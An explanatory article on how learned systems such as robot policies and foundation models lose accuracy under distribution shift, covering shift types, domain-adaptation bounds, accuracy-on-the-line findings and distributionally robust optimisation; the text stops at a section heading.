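# Robust Learning Theory for Robots and Foundation Models: How Learned Systems Behave under Distribution Shift

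## What distribution shift is and what a robustness guarantee claims

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it receives in use. Nearly every deployed system encounters some. Robust learning theory studies how much performance a system can lose as a result, and what assumptions about the shift are needed to prove a limit on that loss. The field draws on statistics, control theory and computer security, and its terminology is inconsistent. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the standard phrase "out-of-distribution data" has no generally agreed definition.

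### A new kitchen and an unfamiliar language

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put dishes in the sink in one kitchen, and its owner moves it to another kitchen. The counter is higher, the light comes from the other side, and the plates are of a kind not seen in training. The arm follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Such policies are usually trained by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. The network then learns, by supervised learning, to predict the action from the observation.

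Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, actually ran this experiment at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their system is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A foundation model is a large model, such as a large language model, pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes robot commands as a special type of language, which is almost literally true of how $\pi_{0.5}$ is pretrained. Movements are turned into tokens, like the words of a text, and the network learns to predict the next token.

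Only about 400 hours of the training data showed mobile robots doing housework, in about 100 homes. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. In tests in three real homes that were absent from the data, the robot consistently succeeded at a range of tidying tasks, with ten trials per task in each home.

A second experiment, in mock homes, is more informative about shift. The team trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, holding the number of distinct training samples fixed, and average performance generally rose with the number of locations. They also trained a control on data from the test homes themselves. The 104-location model did about as well as the control, so on those tasks little of the performance loss from moving to a new home remained. Two other baselines left out the web data and the data from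 other robots in pretraining. Both did much worse, including the one trained on data from the test homes. A robot can fail even in a kitchen it was trained on, so a failure in a new kitchen is not necessarily caused by the shift.

For language models, the counterpart is a task unlike anything common in the training text. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked five frontier models to solve 80 short programming problems in mainstream languages and in five deliberately odd ones, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands and a memory tape. Public code in the odd languages is scarce, with 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer GitHub repositories than for Python. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the odd languages, the best score for any model with any of five prompting methods was 11.2%. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from distribution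 shift and how much from plain difficulty, because, as Sharma and Chopra say, these languages are hard by design.

In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents a workspace, an interpreter to run their programs, and three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4, one of the models from the first study, now averaged 99.7% over four of the languages. For Brainfuck, it made the task more familiar by mostly writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and solved 79 of 80 problems that way. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29. That is still well above the five problems it solved in the first study with a few rounds of interpreter feedback, which suggests that the workspace itself also helped. The size of the drop under a shift therefore depends on the whole system,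 including its tools.

### Source, target and expected error

Write $x$ for an input, such as a camera image or a prompt, and $y$ for the correct output. The source distribution $P_S$ is the probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$ behind the training data. The target distribution $P_T$ is the one the system meets in use. A loss $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. For a classifier it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for a robot arm, the distance between the predicted and the demonstrated motion. The expected error of a model $h$ is its average loss over a distribution:

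$$\varepsilon_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}[\ell(h(x),y)],\qquad \varepsilon_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

Developers can estimate $\varepsilon_S$, but users are affected by $\varepsilon_T$. Much of the theory therefore tries to bound $\varepsilon_T$ by $\varepsilon_S$ plus some measure of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets up the problem this way. It also allows $y$ to be random for a given $x$, because real labels are noisy and depend on things the input leaves out. For example, two people tidying the same kitchen may put the same cup in different places.

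Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Suppose a finished model, whose loss lies between 0 and 1, is tested on $n$ fresh examples from $P_S$. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average test loss is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of $\varepsilon_S(h)$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 0.014. The bound does not involve $\varepsilon_T$, so more source examples would tighten the estimate of $\varepsilon_S(h)$ but would not, on their own, give any information about $\varepsilon_T$.

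Two policies can act identically on every view of the training kitchen and differently once the lights go out. No amount of data from the training kitchen can distinguish them, and one of them may be useless in the dark. A robustness guarantee therefore needs an assumption from outside the data that links the source and target distributions, and a better proof cannot remove that need. The standard assumption is that the two distributions are equal, which Sinha and colleagues call "often unrealistic". According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the traditional theory does not explain when robust learning is possible.

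### Covariate, label and concept shift

Some assumptions specify which part of the distribution changes. Any joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor stays fixed. The examples below come from Sinha and colleagues.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while the correct output for each input, described by $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a delivery drone's vision model may be trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the model should still label the trees in them as trees.

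Label shift means that $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, an operator might move a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians on the road. Pedestrians there look much the same as in the training data, but because they were rarer in that data, the detector will miss too many of them when the image is ambiguous.

In concept shift, the relation $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. For example, as the drone's actuators wear out, the same command produces a different motion, so the learned dynamics model becomes wrong even on inputs it has processed thousands of times.

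Under covariate shift, the old examples are still correct, but too few of them resemble the new inputs. Concept shift makes some of the old examples wrong, so collecting more like them does not help. Real shifts tend to mix the two. The new kitchen looks different, which is covariate shift, and if the household keeps its cups in another cupboard, the right action for a given picture has changed as well. The classification also depends on what counts as input. If someone tells the robot where the cups go, that instruction becomes part of $x$. The right action for each combination of picture and instruction is then the same in both homes, so only covariate shift remains.

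### Shift from outside and shift from the policy's own actions

What causes the shift matters more for the theory than which factor changes. Some shifts have causes outside the algorithm, such as dusk falling, new users arriving or an adversary tampering with the input. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. It contrasts this with "auto-induced" shift, where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, a news recommender that favours inflammatory articles can drive moderate readers away, which changes the readership it then serves. Auto-induced shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. The i.i.d. assumption rules out both kinds of shift.

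A robot's own actions normally cause distribution shift, because each action affects the next observation. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in the task. The horizon can be large. $\pi_{0.5}$ sends its robot commands 50 times a second, and many of its tasks last two to five minutes, so rollouts of those tasks contain 6,000 to 15,000 commands.

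Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, write the environment as a rule $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the action. An expert policy $\pi^\star$ chooses the actions during the demonstrations, so $u_t=\pi^\star(x_t)$, and the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses them when the robot is in use. The rule $f$ and the distribution of starting states stay the same, but the robot meets different states because the clone differs slightly from the expert. If an arm drifts a centimetre to the left, it sees a view that the recordings may not contain, and its next prediction may be worse. The growth of error along this path is called compounding error.

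The mathematics changes because the target distribution $P_T$ now depends on the policy. With an external shift one can, at least in principle, write down $P_T$ or a set of candidates for it and then look for a policy that does well there. When the policy causes the shift, each attempt to improve the policy also changes $P_T$. However, the policy can also limit some of the damage. Sinha and colleagues suggest, for example, that a drone could avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data. A language model that writes more than one word is in a similar position to the robot, since every word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

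Both causes can act in a single rollout. For example, an unfamiliar plate can make the gripper slip, which puts the arm in a position that was not in any demonstration.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee is a theorem about performance after a shift. It must specify what may change, by how much, what result is guaranteed, and with what probability. For example, a guarantee for a road-sign classifier might be that if the brightness of each pixel in a given image changes by at most 2% of the full range, the classifier's answer is certain to stay the same. Without the 2% limit, no useful classifier could meet this guarantee, because enough darkening turns every sign black.

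The limit is also the hardest part for practitioners to choose. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how large a set of shifts to guard against. If the set is too small, the next real kitchen may lie outside it, but if it is too large, it includes kitchens so strange that no useful guarantee holds in all of them.

A guarantee also rests on assumptions, and it matters whether anyone can check them. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. The experimenters then put other objects on the table and ran 50 rollouts in each of two settings. With no other red object in view, the robot succeeded 38 times, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, and the bound fell to 3.5%. A user who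 needs a 60% success rate can therefore accept only the first setting.

Here the guarantee allows only for chance variation within a setting. It concerns the long-run success rate, and the 95% refers to chance in the results of the 50 trials. It assumes that future runs resemble those trials, which an operator can test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends controlling the initial conditions of each rollout, such as object positions, lighting and camera placement, because learned robots are highly sensitive to them. If the robot starts from the same conditions as last month and succeeds less often, something else has probably shifted.

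A different guarantee for the same robot might be of the type in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). That paper considers a policy trained to imitate only successful runs, and proves that its success probability differs from that of a perfect imitator by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Here $\Delta$ is the policy's excess prediction loss on recorded successes, and $M$ measures the shift by comparing how often the learned policy visits each situation with how often the successful runs did. If $\Delta=0.02$, the bound is 10 percentage points for $M=1$ and 50 points for $M=25$. For $M=100$ it is 100 points, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that.

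The theorem is correct, and $M$ is worth worrying about, but the recordings alone do not determine it because it depends on where the robot goes when it runs by itself. The paper acknowledges that such shift terms are "often difficult to interpret or control". One could estimate $M$ by running the robot, but anyone who can run it can count its successes instead.

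## How much error can rise on new data

A bound on the loss of performance needs a number for the size of the shift. One candidate is the density ratio $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which is how many times more likely an input is under the target distribution than under the source distribution. Suppose the shift is pure covariate shift, so the correct output for each input stays the same, and suppose the ratio never exceeds some number $B$. Write $e_h(x)$ for the average loss of a model $h$ on the input $x$. Then

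$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\sum_x P_T(x)\,e_h(x)=\sum_x P_S(x)\,w(x)\,e_h(x)\;\le\;B\,\varepsilon_S(h),$$

with integrals in place of the sums if the inputs are continuous. A model with 1% source error and $B=20$ therefore has at most 20% target error.

The target error can reach this limit. Suppose night pictures make up 1% of a drone's training data and 20% of the pictures it takes in use. The ratio is then 20 for night pictures and about 0.8 for daytime ones. A vision model that gets every daytime picture right and every night picture wrong has 1% source error and 20% target error. If the same 1% of mistakes were spread evenly over day and night, the target error would stay at 1%. The source error alone does not show which pictures the model gets wrong, so the bound has to cover the worst case.

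If the target distribution contains inputs that could not have appeared in training, the ratio for those inputs has a zero in the denominator, so $B$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. This happens when a robot moves to a new kitchen, because no camera in the old kitchens could have produced the pictures it now receives. $B$ can also be too large to be useful when the two distributions overlap completely. If an input has 100 independent features and the ratio for each can reach 1.1, the ratio for the whole input can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If a sensor reading follows a bell curve and its mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the ratio is $e^{0.1x-0.005}$ (with $x$ measured in standard deviations from the old mean), which grows without limit as $x$ grows. That shift would harm almost no model, but $B$ is infinite because it depends on the most extreme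 input, however rare.

### Source error, divergence and λ

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a bound that can stay useful when the ratio is infinite. In one of its examples, a spam filter learns from the email of one group of users and must then work for a new user. The filter is a rule $h$ that labels each message 0 or 1, and the learner picks it from a fixed class of rules $H$, such as all linear classifiers.

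A natural way to compare two distributions is to find the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons against this. Nobody can estimate that difference accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that have no effect on any rule in $H$. Their alternative, the HΔH-divergence, depends only on how often pairs of rules in the class disagree:

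$$d_{H\Delta H}=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Bigl|\Pr_{x\sim P_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim P_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Bigr|.$$

It lies between 0 and 2. A value of 0.3 means that, for any two rules in the class, the rate of disagreement differs by at most 15 percentage points between source and target. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\bigr].$$

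Here $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single rule in the class can reach on both distributions. If the source error is 5%, the divergence is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 2%, the target error is at most $5\%+15\%+2\%=22\%$.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that attains $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two rules disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on target data. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source data by at most half the divergence. Whenever the two rules disagree on source data, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound, which holds even if source and target do not overlap or their labels do not agree exactly.

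The divergence can also be estimated from unlabelled data alone. One mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell which distribution each came from. Each candidate classifier is defined by a pair of rules in $H$ and marks the inputs on which they disagree. If the best candidate misassigns a fraction $a$ of the source inputs and a fraction $b$ of the target inputs, the estimated divergence is $2(1-a-b)$. Guessing at random gives $a+b=1$ and a divergence of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. In the example, a divergence of 0.3 means that the best classifier is wrong 42.5% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

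There are two practical difficulties. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so people use whatever classifier their training procedure finds. If a better one exists, the estimated divergence is too low and the "bound" computed from it may fail. The estimate also needs a margin for chance. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each distribution, the theorem adds

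$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the bound, which then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $v$ is the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For $v=10$, $m=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 20 percentage points, which would turn the 22% into 42%. For $v$ equal to a million, which is modest for a neural network, it takes nearly 700 million examples from each distribution to bring the margin below 100 points.

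A more flexible class can also loosen the bound in a way unrelated to the margin. Enlarging $H$ can only lower $\lambda$, because the minimum is taken over more rules, but it can only raise the divergence. For example, a large network can easily learn to tell pictures of two kitchens apart. Half the divergence is then close to 1, so the bound rules out almost no error rate.

$\lambda$ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone, because its definition includes the target error. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as the old users, 30% of it newsletters, but considers newsletters spam while the old users did not. The inputs have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero, and no amount of unlabelled email would show the disagreement. Yet any rule misclassifies each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%. Enough labelled email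 from the new user would make it possible to estimate $\lambda$, but also to measure the filter's target error directly.

A few target labels still help with training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise a mixed error, $\alpha$ times the target error plus $1-\alpha$ times the source error. It differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda)$. In the example, this bound is 17 points for $\alpha=0$ and 8.5 for $\alpha=0.5$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the effect of the shift but makes the result depend more on the few target examples, so the best value depends on the divergence and both sample sizes. On a sentiment classification problem, intermediate values worked better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting every example equally.

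### What no algorithm can do without target labels

The bound applies to any rule, including one chosen by a learner that ignores the target data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even an algorithm that studies the unlabelled target inputs before choosing its rule cannot guarantee low target error when only the divergence or only $\lambda$ is small. In either case, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples the algorithm gets, there is a problem on which it has at least 50% target error with probability at least one half. This holds even under covariate shift.

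The construction for a small divergence can be pictured as a street. The source distribution covers 1,000 odd-numbered houses, all with label 0, and the target distribution covers the 1,000 even-numbered houses between them. Each rule in $H$ gives label 1 to every house up to some number and label 0 to the rest, so the houses on which any two rules disagree form one unbroken stretch. The numbers of odd and even houses in any stretch differ by at most one, so the divergence is at most 0.002. No house belongs to both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever labels the even houses have.

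Suppose those labels are either all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it picks, its target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the labels are all 1, $\lambda$ is close to 1, but the learner cannot determine this from its data.

To make $\lambda$ small, let the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the target inputs between 0.99 and 1. The source labels are 1 up to 0.97, then 0 up to 0.99, then 1 again. Between 0.99 and 1, the source and target inputs alternate like the houses, and the target labels are again either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the rule that labels everything 1 makes no target errors and is wrong on 2% of the source. If they are all 0, the rule that switches from 1 to 0 at 0.97 makes no target errors and is wrong on 1% of the source. In either case, one of these rules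 does well on both distributions, but the learner cannot tell which.

Reweighting, a popular remedy for covariate shift, does no better here. It gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target inputs. Ordinary training would choose the switch at 0.97, which has the lower source error, and so would label all the target inputs 0. Reweighting would label them all 1, because it concentrates on the last stretch, where the source labels are 1. Depending on the true labels, reweighting either cuts the target error from 100% to 0 or raises it from 0 to 100%.

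The density-ratio bound is consistent with these results because $B$ is infinite in both constructions. As Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note for their examples, the same problems would appear in practice if every input had a tiny probability under the source distribution. $B$ would then be finite but enormous, and a learner would need a correspondingly large sample before it encountered the inputs that matter.

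The remaining option is to assume that both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small. The earlier bound shows that this is enough, and the covariate shift assumption then adds nothing to the guarantee. Alternatively, one can collect target labels, assume a modest $B$, or let the system decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues want an assumption that an expert in the application could judge, and their impression was that very few of the assumptions in use met their requirements. I think a small $\lambda$ is one of the better candidates, because someone who knows both kitchens can often tell whether one way of putting the dishes away would be right in both, even if they can't estimate $\lambda$ itself.

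### Accuracy on the line

Both bounds allow for the worst case, but the models people actually train may behave much more regularly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They trained many models on the same source data and plotted each one's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on held-out source data. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

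The line is clearest after a probit transform of the accuracies, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, which spreads out accuracies near 100%. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for on this scale.

| Source data | Target data | $R^2$ | Models |
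|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | The same kind of images with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
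| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Apart from the last row, these relationships are very tight. Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, changing its size or giving it only 1% of the training data changed both accuracies but kept it on the same line. Source accuracy closely predicted target accuracy, even though target accuracy was usually much lower. The divergence bound can't explain this, because it only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. For example, a bound of 22% on the error allows any error from 0 to 22%.

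Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$, the source accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|))$. Substituting the shifted centres and spread gives

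$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. The second term does depend on the classifier, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the source has about 91.9% on the target, and one with 84.1% on the source has about 75.8%.

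The model also suggests when the line can fail. If an adversary chooses $\Delta$ after inspecting the classifiers, the second term need not be small. If pretraining data contains information about $\Delta$, the pretrained model can lie above the line. The line can also fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. Miller and colleagues checked this last prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the test images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

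Their most serious exception was tumour detection in tissue images, where the target images came from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A hospital could not have used source accuracy to tell which of those models would work on its own images.

Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on the source data) stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. The ImageNet models that could classify CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning lay above the usual line, so their accuracy on new data was closer to their accuracy on old data.

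A model's distance above the line is called its effective robustness, a measure that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori and others. It is the model's measured target accuracy minus the target accuracy predicted from its source accuracy, using a line fitted to models trained only on source data. On the line with slope 0.7, a model with 84.1% source accuracy and 80% target accuracy has an effective robustness of about 4 percentage points. A model with 97.7% source accuracy and 91.9% target accuracy has none, although it is more accurate on both distributions.

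*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers and found that 14 of the 15 most accurate on shifted data were vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The best of them reached 87% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 79% for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. Vision-language models therefore do well on shifted data, but these raw accuracies don't show how much better they do than their accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

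### When better models do worse

Several papers from 2025 give reasons not to assume that improving accuracy on old data will also improve it on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data and nuisance features together are enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. For example, a flexible model can fit wrong training labels by using details unrelated to the task, such as a smudge on the lens, and relying on those details may cause more errors once the camera changes.

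The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more universal than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations, which help on source data and fail on target data. Under those conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They do on most leading benchmarks, so a good score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a model avoids spurious correlations.

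Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures within benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a large subset of the target examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. They measured the correlation between source accuracy and subset accuracy again on other models, to check that the subset did not merely reflect quirks of the models used to find it.

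The subset that made up the largest share of its dataset contained 55,000 of 71,433 target chest X-rays, or 77%. The task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all the target images but −0.60 on the subset. This can happen when large gains on the remaining images outweigh small losses on the subset. For example, if a model with higher source accuracy scores 2 points lower than another model on the subset and 20 points higher on the rest, its overall target accuracy is still about 3 points higher.

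The reversal covered 25,000 of 52,823 examples in a dataset of online comments, but only 250 of 3,929 in a set of photographs, paintings and sketches. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to find the subset had different architectures from the models used to test it.

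Still, the researchers chose these subsets because the correlation on them was negative. The tests on other models show that the reversal comes from the images rather than from particular models, but a hospital can't use those tests to determine whether its next patient belongs to such a subset. For chest X-rays there are some clues, since models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the membranes around the lungs). Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the overall correlation "is often" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, but weakened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

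Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without any fine-tuning, and the reversal disappeared. On the selected subsets, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive for every dataset reported, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as good news about pretraining, because the experiment no longer compares old data with new. The models were not explicitly trained on either the source or the target images, so both sets may be new to them. Alternatively, both may be familiar, because many of these datasets are public and could have been in the pretraining data.

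The same problem is worse for language models, because their training text covers so much that it is hard to say which tests count as old data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a benchmark defines a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, so a change in any of these is also a shift. Very high source accuracy doesn't help much either. The top models in Sharma and Chopra's programming study all scored 100% in Python, so their Python scores could not predict which would do best in Brainfuck.

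How much a model appears to worsen on new data also depends on the measure. Developers often track a language model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that it assigns to the correct output, so lower is better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares perplexity with a standard accuracy score (micro-$F_1$) across a model's training checkpoints. On data like the training data, accuracy rose as perplexity fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On data from another distribution, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

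A model's perplexity can worsen while its accuracy improves if the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose an early checkpoint answers 7 of 10 questions correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on those seven and 0.3 on the other three. Its perplexity is about 2.1. A later checkpoint answers 8 correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on those eight but only 0.001 on the other two. Its perplexity is about 4.0. A developer who chose between them by perplexity on the new data would pick the early checkpoint, even though it is less accurate.

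## Guarantees over a set of distributions or environments

When nobody knows the target distribution, a developer can still write down a set of distributions that might turn up and train the model for the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Write $\mathcal U$ for the ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the guarantee has to hold. DRO looks for the model $h$ that solves

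$$\min_h\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

The inner problem finds the distribution in $\mathcal U$ on which a given model has the highest expected loss. The outer problem picks the model that minimizes this worst-case loss. If the target distribution belongs to $\mathcal U$, the target error cannot exceed this minimized worst-case loss, so the choice of $\mathcal U$ is the only assumption that links source and target.

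Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a vendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined only by these two values always includes some implausible distributions. Later researchers therefore built sets from all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, typically that of the recorded data. The choice of distance measure determines which inputs the distributions in the set can include.

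### Reweighting old inputs and moving to new ones

An f-divergence measures the distance through the density ratio $w$ of $Q$ to the training distribution. It is the average of $f(w)$ over the training distribution, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The best-known case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with $f(w)=w\ln w$. For the drone whose night pictures rise from 1% of the training data to 20% of the pictures in use, the KL divergence is about 0.43 if nothing else changes. A set of radius 0.1 allows night pictures to rise only to about 8%, so a guarantee over that set would not cover this drone.

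A distribution in an f-divergence set of this kind can change how often old inputs occur, but it cannot include an input that had zero probability in training. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give this as the reason such sets do not suit adversarial robustness, where an attacker creates new inputs. For the same reason, these sets exclude a new kitchen, however large the radius. If the developer centres the set on the recorded examples, the adversary can only repeat some recordings more often than others.

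Sets built from known groups have the same limit. In group DRO, the developer divides the data into groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and $\mathcal U$ contains every mixture of them. A mixture's error is a weighted average of the groups' errors, so it is highest when the mixture consists only of the worst group. If a model's error is 4%, 6% and 20% at three hospitals, its worst-case error is 20%, whatever share of the patients each hospital contributes. The guarantee does not cover a fourth hospital unless its patients resemble a mixture of the first three.

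The Wasserstein distance can be small even when the new distribution contains inputs absent from the old one. It is the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. Pictures of a kitchen in slightly dimmer light may all differ from the original pictures, but the two distributions are still close because each picture needs only a small change.

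With one assumption about the loss, this distance gives a simple bound. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving an example by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $L\,d$. Let $Q$ lie within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training distribution $P_S$, and pair each training example $z$ with the example $z'$ to which the cheapest rearrangement moves it. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_{P_S}[\ell]=\mathbb E[\ell(z')-\ell(z)]\;\le\;L\,\mathbb E[d(z,z')]\;\le\;L\,r,$$

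so the worst-case loss over the whole set is at most the average loss plus $L\,r$. With an average loss of 0.10, $L=2$ and $r=0.05$, it is at most $0.10+2\times0.05=0.20$.

To train against such a set, researchers use an equivalent form of the inner problem, which Birrell and Shen state as

$$\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{\lambda r+\mathbb E_{P_S}\bigl[\sup_{z'}\bigl(\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

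Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each training example, the algorithm searches for an altered version that raises the loss by more than the penalty, and trains on that version. At $\lambda=L$ no alteration does this, which gives the bound $L\,r$ again.

The bound requires a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't apply to an error count that jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary. For a large network, $L$ may also be high. With $L=50$, the same radius gives a bound of $0.10+2.5$, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. The sets that Birrell and Shen analyse also don't let the adversary change labels, so they exclude the household that keeps its cups in another cupboard.

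### Choosing the set

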